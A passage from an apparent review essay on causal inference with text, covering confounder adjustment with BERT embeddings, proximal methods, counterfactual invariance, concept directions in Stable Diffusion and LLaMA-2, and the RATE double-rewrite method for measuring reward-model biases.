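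1. Fine-tune DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with one output that predicts the outcome for polite texts and another for rude ones. A third output predicts the treatment. It helps the model retain confounding information during training, and the analyst then discards it.
2. For each document, use a model trained on other documents to predict both outcomes, Q̂(0, x) and Q̂(1, x).
3. Estimate a new propensity score from these two numbers alone. Polite and rude complaints can have the same pair of predictions, so the new score need not be 0 or 1.
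4. Put the predictions and the new score into the version of A-IPTW for treated units.

The method relies on the earlier text paper's result that adjusting for the two expected outcomes is sufficient. A propensity score is much easier to estimate from these two numbers than from a whole document, so the confidence intervals are valid in large samples if the error in Q̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). An estimate from the outcome model alone would need the much faster rate of 1/√n. Even the slower rate is hard to achieve, because the model's output for rude texts must also make accurate predictions for polite texts, which it was not trained on.

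The method estimates a controlled direct effect, which is the average change in outcome if the treated documents lost the treatment while every part of the text that depends on something besides the treatment stayed the same. If people express politeness differently in complaints about mortgages and about credit cards, the method holds that subject-specific wording fixed and excludes any effect it has on the reply. Gui and Veitch also assume that readers perceive the politeness the writer intended.

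They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, comparing five-star reviews with one- and two-star reviews. The confounder was whether the product was a CD, and they simulated the outcomes. The table shows their results for a true effect of 1.0. Coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in 100 simulations.

| | Low noise, weaker confounding | Low noise, stronger confounding | High noise, weaker confounding | High noise, stronger confounding |
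|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, no adjustment | 1.07 | 2.14 | 1.07 | 2.14 |
| Bias, outcome model only | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Bias, new method | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Coverage, outcome model only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coverage, new method | 57% | 84% | 87% | 80% |

When the true effect was zero, the outcome model alone was slightly more accurate in one of the four settings, with a bias of 0.08 against 0.11. Otherwise the new method did much better, though its confidence intervals were still too narrow. Gui and Veitch attribute the narrow intervals to errors in Q̂, because coverage was close to 95% in the half of the simulations with the most accurate outcome predictions.

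The choice of model in the third step mattered a great deal. In theory, a simple nearest-neighbour method is good enough with unlimited data, but in these simulations its coverage was between 0% and 39%. Logistic regression did about as well as the best model tested.

They also analysed real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Before adjustment, polite complaints were 4 percentage points less likely to receive a response within 15 days; after adjustment, they were 20 points more likely to receive one (interval 17 to 23 points). The adjustment moved the estimate by 24 points and no experiment exists to check the result, though a positive effect is plausible.

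Neubrander and colleagues prefer to remove the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated" in a review, before the model learns its embedding. They prove that this preserves overlap if the remaining text is related to the treatment only through the confounders. Their method does not depend on accurate outcome predictions, but the analyst has to know which words to remove.

Neither approach solves the timing problem in the theorem example, where the authors write the abstract after proving the theorem. In *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data*, Zhang and Zhang (2022) therefore reject a paper's words as covariates and would instead adjust for its listed topics, authors and affiliations. This loses the information about content that led Veitch and his co-authors to use the text.

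### Independent tests of text adjustment

In *Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (2020), Weld, West and colleagues ran 648 experiments with nine methods on the posting histories of Reddit and Twitter users. They added invented posts, for example about a cancer diagnosis, to the histories of half the users, and made treatment and outcome depend on which half a user was in. Causal BERT was too slow for histories longer than about 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average Reddit history had over 1,500. The team therefore built SHERBERT, a variant that embeds each post separately and then combines the results.

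In one test, the treatment raised the chance of the outcome by 90 percentage points for half the users and lowered it by 90 for the others, so the average effect was zero. Eight of the nine methods still estimated a significant effect. The ninth, SHERBERT, avoided this error only when the researchers grouped users by propensity score instead of weighting them. SHERBERT generally did well with 3,200 training histories, but with less data it did worse than methods that only record which words and word pairs appear. Topic models trained without information about the treatment did worst in most tests, which fits Veitch's argument for training embeddings on the causal problem.

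Weld and colleagues also reanalysed the Reddit gender data from the 2019 text paper. The methods gave different estimates of the effect, and those that predicted the gender label most accurately tended to give the smallest. This is a reason not to choose an embedding by how well it predicts treatment, since very accurate prediction can indicate poor overlap. But all nine methods used propensity scores without an outcome model, so the study did not test the estimators that Veitch and his co-authors recommend.

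Embeddings may not need the extra training. In *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) left BERT unchanged and used its embeddings of 50,000 film reviews, with the review's sentiment as the confounder. A doubly robust estimator with plain linear models removed the bias. The estimator remained strongly biased with random forests or the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Estimates from the outcome model alone were also strongly biased.

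They explain this by noting that rotating all the embeddings in the same way changes every coordinate but loses no information, and that nothing in BERT's original training favours one rotation over another. So there is no reason to expect a confounder to occupy only a few coordinates, as the lasso assumes, or to suit a random forest's splits on single coordinates.

Adjusting for unchanged embeddings did not always reduce bias, even with linear models. In *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) used 18,331 newsgroup posts, and the confounder was whether a post was about computers. The true effect was 2, and the unadjusted estimate had a bias of 0.153. Adjusting for pre-trained embeddings with a doubly robust estimator increased the bias to 0.187.

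They had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding as a long list of features, only a few of which are active in any one text. With the same estimator, this reduced the bias to 0.048. Matching posts on these features reduced it to 0.036, with 91% coverage, but only 0.29% of the treated posts had matches. That was enough in the simulation because the effect was the same for every post, but in a real study the estimate would describe very few of the documents.

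The results depend heavily on such choices, and researchers have little to guide them when working with real data. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), another simulation of text adjustment, acknowledges that knowing the true effect helped identify the best neural network. It recommends that researchers with real data choose a model by how well it predicts outcomes in held-out data.

### Using two texts instead of one

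Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, drop the assumption that one text contains everything needed for adjustment. They treat a model's prediction from a text as an imperfect measurement of the confounder. In the invented conference from the background section, the raw gap in acceptance was 12 points and the true effect was zero. Suppose a language model guesses each paper's subject from its abstract and is right 80% of the time. Adjusting for the guessed subject still leaves a gap of about 9 points, because each guessed group mixes theory and applied papers, and within each group theory papers are still more likely to have a theorem.

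The analyst can correct for errors in the first guess by making a second guess from a different text, provided the two guesses have unrelated errors. The analyst uses the treatment and the second guess to predict the first guess, then regresses the outcome on the treatment and this prediction. This works because guesses with unrelated errors agree more often than chance only when both reflect the real subject. In the conference example, a second guess with 80% accuracy and independent errors would bring the estimate to zero, given enough papers.

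In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, this method estimated the effect as 1.30 or 1.34 when the two guesses came from separate texts, depending on whether one or two models produced them. When both guesses came from the same text, the estimates were 1.43 or 1.41, and the confidence intervals did not include the true effect.

Chen and colleagues then used real hospital notes, from which two language models predicted whether a patient had a particular heart condition. Before estimating anything, they checked how strongly the two sets of predictions were associated. Too weak an association suggests that the predictions are uninformative, and too strong a one suggests that the notes share something besides the diagnosis. The estimates had little bias in the two settings that passed this check and were often biased in those that failed. In one failed setting, which involved hypertension,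 the models' predictions were right only 49% and 52% of the time.

The check can catch serious failures but cannot prove that the errors are unrelated, and the analyst has to choose the upper limit for the association. The method also needs two suitable texts about each unit, both written before the treatment. Hospitals often have these, but a conference usually has only one abstract per paper.

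## 2021–2026: From the effects of text to a causal definition of concepts

The theorem and gender-label studies treated the text only as something to adjust for, but the question about polite complaints concerns the effect of the wording itself. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020), which Veitch co-wrote, explained what that question means before Gui and Veitch dealt with its overlap problem.

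An experimenter could tell people to write politely, so the effect of a writer's intention is well defined. But polite writers may also choose different topics or write at greater length, and nobody records all of these habits. The reader decides how quickly to reply, so Pryzant and colleagues instead estimate the effect of the politeness the reader perceives, adjusting for everything else the reader takes from the text. This effect equals the effect of the writer's intention if readers always perceive what writers intend.

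Nobody records perceived politeness either, so analysts label complaints with a classifier or a word list, and errors in these labels shrink the estimated effect. Suppose politeness raises the chance of a prompt reply by 10 percentage points for every complaint. If a tenth of the complaints labelled polite are really rude, and a tenth of those labelled rude are really polite, the estimate is 10 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 8 points. The estimate has the correct sign as long as the labels are better than chance and politeness doesn't help some complaints while hurting others.

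Their method, TextCause, first trains a classifier to find texts that the word list missed, then adjusts for the text with DistilBERT. In simulations with Amazon music reviews, where the true effect was between 8 and 19 points, its average error was 0.4 points, compared with 3.6 without adjustment. TextCause slightly overshot in all four settings with strong confounding, giving 10.27 in one where the truth was 10.03, although Pryzant and colleagues write that adjusting for the text always shrank the effect, as their theory predicts. In a harder simulation, the true effect was −15 points, and adjusting only for the type of product gave +6. TextCause gave +0.5, which is closer to the truth but still has the wrong sign.

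In real complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, adjustment raised the estimated benefit of politeness from 3 points to 10. The adjusted estimate is about half the effect Gui and Veitch later found with a different sample and method.

### Text as confounder, outcome or treatment

Feder and 12 colleagues, including Veitch, classified this research by the role of the text. When text stands in for a confounder, as the abstracts did in the theorem study, the assumptions of no unobserved confounding and overlap may both fail.

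When text is the outcome, the main threat is to consistency, the assumption that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. This is true even in a randomized experiment. Suppose a forum suspends some users for a day and others for a week, then measures how toxic their later posts are. If the analyst clusters all the posts together to separate toxic from harmless ones, each user's measured outcome depends partly on how long everyone else was suspended. The analyst can avoid this by developing the measure on one set of posts and estimating the effect on another.

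When text is the treatment, the confounders are in the same text. An analyst studying whether the word "you" makes posts more offensive has to separate its effect from the effects of politeness and any other property of the writing that affects offence.

The second half of the survey applies causal ideas to language models. One example is a classifier that diagnoses patients from the notes of several hospitals. If one hospital sees more cases of a disease and begins its notes with a standard paragraph, the classifier may learn to rely on that paragraph and then do badly at other hospitals. In an invariance test, researchers rewrite a note in another hospital's style without changing the diagnosis, and the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test checks that the prediction changes when they change the diagnosis and as little else as possible.

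Causal questions are in one way easier to answer about a model than about people. A conference decides on only one version of a paper, but a researcher can run a classifier on two versions of a note and compare the results. Writing the second version is harder. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while keeping "everything else" the same. Even converting American to British English raises doubts. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but it is less clear whether "congress" should become "parliament".

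### Predictors that ignore an attribute

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the invariance test into a definition. Let Z be an attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

This is potential-outcomes notation, applied to the model's input text. Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check the condition directly. Veitch and his co-authors instead worked out what it implies for such data. An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect, and how that part relates to Z depends on whether the label causes the text or vice versa.

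A film review is a case where the label causes the text, because the reviewer writes to explain a rating Y. The film's genre Z also affects the wording. Suppose 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films have good ratings, and a predictor identifies every rating correctly from words that have nothing to do with genre. It will predict a good rating for 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films, so its predictions are correlated with genre, but only because the ratings are. Among films with the same rating, genre provides no further information about the prediction. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies

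f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Forcing the predictions to be independent of genre overall would make this predictor worse for no reason.

The text causes the label when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Here Y is the vote and Z is the review's sentiment. The two may have a common cause, for example if book reviews are more positive and book buyers vote more generously. Any connection between sentiment and the part of the text it does not affect has to run through the votes, which both of them influence. Two causes of the same thing can be unrelated to each other, so the invariant predictor satisfies

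f(X) ⊥ Z

without holding Y fixed. This fails if the votes and sentiment helped determine which reviews entered the dataset. Keeping only reviews that are either positive or helpful, say, makes the two causes correlated among the reviews that remain. With selection but no common cause, the independence given Y applies again, provided that the association between Z and Y is purely spurious.

To train such a predictor, Veitch and his co-authors add a penalty for differences between the predictions for Z=0 and Z=1, either overall or separately for each value of Y. They tested both versions on Amazon clothing reviews. For each review, they set Z to 0 or 1 at random and used it to choose which of two meaningless suffixes to add to common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that Z matched the rating (high or low) only 30% of the time, which meant the suffix helped predict the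 rating in the training data.

Swapping the suffixes in test reviews changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of cases for a BERT model trained with the penalty that holds Y fixed. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%. Under the theory, the first penalty is the better choice here because the rating causes the text. In another dataset where the label caused the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

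The right penalty also helped when the test data differed from the training data. In the helpfulness experiment, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful in training. A model without a penalty did worse than chance on test data where 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones were helpful. Models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set but much more accurate on data unlike it.

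Invariance implies the independence condition, but a predictor can satisfy that condition without being invariant. An invariant predictor can also be worse than necessary, because it ignores every part of the text that Z affects, even parts that would help it predict in any dataset.

### Concepts between the prompt and the image

In the work on invariance, Z was an attribute that a model should ignore. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023), Wang, Gui and colleagues instead wanted to find such an attribute in a model and change it. They worked with Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts.

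Their definition starts from how people write captions. A person picks out the information in an image that matters for a description, then puts it into words. A concept is any variable that this information determines, such as whether the image shows a mathematician, but not whether its fourteenth pixel is red. Image generation reverses this process, so the prompt sets the probabilities of the concepts, and the concepts set the probabilities of the image. For example, "A portrait of a mathematician" almost always produces a man, although the prompt doesn't specify sex.

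Stable Diffusion begins with noise and changes it step by step. At each step it uses the score, the gradient of log p(image | prompt), which is the direction that makes the image more probable given the prompt. Wang and colleagues show that the score separates neatly under a condition they call causal separability. Two concepts Z and W meet it if they affect separate parts of the image, y_Z and y_W, so that

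p(y | z, w) = p(y_Z | z) × p(y_W | w) × (a factor that depends on neither)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient leaves it a sum. The score then has one term for each concept, so replacing the term for artistic style leaves the term for the subject alone. To find the part of the score that belongs to sex, Wang and colleagues subtract the score for "a man" from the score for "a woman". If P is the projection onto this difference, the edited score is

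(I − P) × score of the original prompt + P × score of the new prompt

They tested the method on 49 unusual combinations of style and subject, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. Ten raters preferred its images 48% of the time, compared with 16% for ordinary prompting and 16% for adding the two scores. The raters judged all the images bad in the remaining 20% of cases.

Sex and species do not meet the condition. Male deer have antlers and men don't, so no part of an image shows sex independently of species. Wang and colleagues computed a direction for sex from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", then tried to use it to turn a portrait of a nurse into a portrait of a man. This failed, as their theory predicts, though it is the only such failure they show.

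### Counterfactual pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) extended the definition to language models in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept as any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation. Formally, it is again a latent variable that the prompt influences and that influences the output. In practice, they specify a concept with counterfactual pairs. "King" and "queen" differ only in sex, as do "man" and "woman", so together such pairs define the concept male⇒female.

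The definition explains some familiar findings about language models. A model turns the prompt x into a vector λ(x), has another vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

λ(x) · [γ(queen) − γ(king)]

If the differences for all male–female pairs point in the same direction, that direction works as a probe, a formula for reading a concept from the model's vectors. Its inner product with λ(x) shows whether the model favours the female word. The same expression shows how to steer the model. Adding a vector to λ(x) raises the odds of "queen" if the added vector has a positive inner product with the male–female direction. The choice between "king" and the French "roi" doesn't change if the added vector's inner product with the English–French direction is zero.

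The pairs also avoid misleading correlations. If French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe trained on that dataset could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness. The difference between "king" and "queen" does not reflect this correlation, because both words are English.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Sex and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot switch to both languages at once. Training doesn't determine the angle between two concepts' vectors, because one can stretch the word vectors and compensate in the prompt vectors without changing any probability. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure of angle under which separable concepts should be perpendicular, and estimate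 it from the covariance of the word vectors. With this measure, the same vector can serve as both probe and steering vector.

They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For 26 of them, the vector difference between the two words in a pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. In a steering test, "king" was at first the most likely next word after "Long live the". Adding more of the male–female vector moved "queen" to first place and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

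Most of the concepts were also nearly perpendicular to one another. This alone is weak evidence, because LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The stronger evidence is that related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not perpendicular.

A more serious objection is that the 2024 definition of separability is looser than the one in Concept Algebra. Sex and species seem to meet it because "man", "woman", "buck" and "doe" all exist, yet they are the standard example of concepts that are not separable in images. Even if all four combinations exist, the change that turns a man into a woman may not turn a buck into a doe. One reply is that the definition does not imply that it will. Whether pairs share a direction has to be tested for each concept, and in the test for things and their parts, they did not.

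### What the definition took from causal inference

In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a short talk about this work, Veitch (2023) says the definition uses "tools developed in causal inference and causal representation learning". Causal representation learning is the search for the hidden variables that generate images, text and other data. Veitch adds that a concept qualifies if people can describe a change and make it coherently, even if the concept does not exist for the model.

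The work on concepts shares three ideas with the earlier work on text. It treats "king" and "queen" as two potential outcomes. It treats a concept as a latent variable between the prompt and the output, much as a paper's subject was a latent variable behind its abstract. It also aims to change one factor while leaving the rest alone, as in the theorem question.

But the definition does not use adjustment, propensity scores or sensitivity analysis. Those methods are for observational data, where the researcher did not control the treatment. A researcher who can edit a model's vector and run the model again does not need them, and neither outcome is missing, because "king" and "queen" are both in the vocabulary. Separability resembles overlap but is a different kind of condition, because it concerns which combinations are possible, however rare they are.

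The references also suggest that the link between Veitch's early and later work is partly indirect. *Concept Algebra* cites none of his papers on estimating effects. It relates its approach to research on word embeddings and on recovering latent variables, and Park and colleagues credit it as the inspiration for their definition. So although the early and later work share a causal vocabulary, causally sufficient embeddings did not develop step by step into concept directions.

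### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), with Veitch as senior author, returns to estimating effects. It studies reward models, which score a language model's answers and help train it towards what people prefer. Developers would like to know, for instance, whether a reward model favours longer answers. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers has the same confounding problem as the theorem example, because long answers may also be more helpful or better written.

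One way to isolate the effect of length is to have a language model rewrite each answer at a different length and compare the scores, but the model makes other changes too. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, corrects spelling mistakes even when told to change only the length. They therefore have it rewrite each rewritten answer back to its original length, and compare the scores of the two rewrites instead of using the original.

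They demonstrate the method with an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review beginning with "It" was full of spelling mistakes and scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great", had no mistakes, and scored −5.6. Comparing these two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite began with "It" again but had no mistakes, and it also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero.

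The method gives the right average effect under two assumptions:

- The rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same pattern in both directions. If lengthening an answer added headings and shortening it removed them, the effect of the headings would not cancel.
- The reward is a sum of one part that depends on the target attribute and on the features that rewriting never alters, and another part that depends on the features it may alter. A reward model that minded spelling mistakes only in long answers would violate this.

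Write the reward as a(W, Z) + b(ξ), where W is the target attribute, Z is what rewriting leaves alone and ξ is what it may change. The difference between the two rewrites is then

a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ₁) − b(ξ₀)

Since ξ₁ and ξ₀ come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average, leaving the effect of W. The method requires no propensity score, outcome model, or list of confounders.

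In the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. The more they added, the further the raw comparison and the single rewrite moved from zero, while the double rewrite stayed close to it. In several leading reward models, they found much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness with the raw comparison than with the double rewrite, and smaller effects for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. One model designed to reduce that bias improved less than the raw comparison suggested, and may have begun to penalize complexity. These results do not show how a language model trained on a reward model's scores would behave.

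Consistency is again a problem, because telling a model to make an answer "more helpful" and telling it to make the answer more helpful by adding information define different treatments, which may have different effects. Reber and colleagues refine their instructions by reading the results and trying again, and they acknowledge that judging a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

Their experiments also show a limit to defining concepts by changes in isolation. One text in their data was a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites for sentiment, the question was about folding them "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The original question had no sentiment to reverse, so it had no counterfactual pair. Reber and colleagues therefore check for such cases and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently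 well defined.
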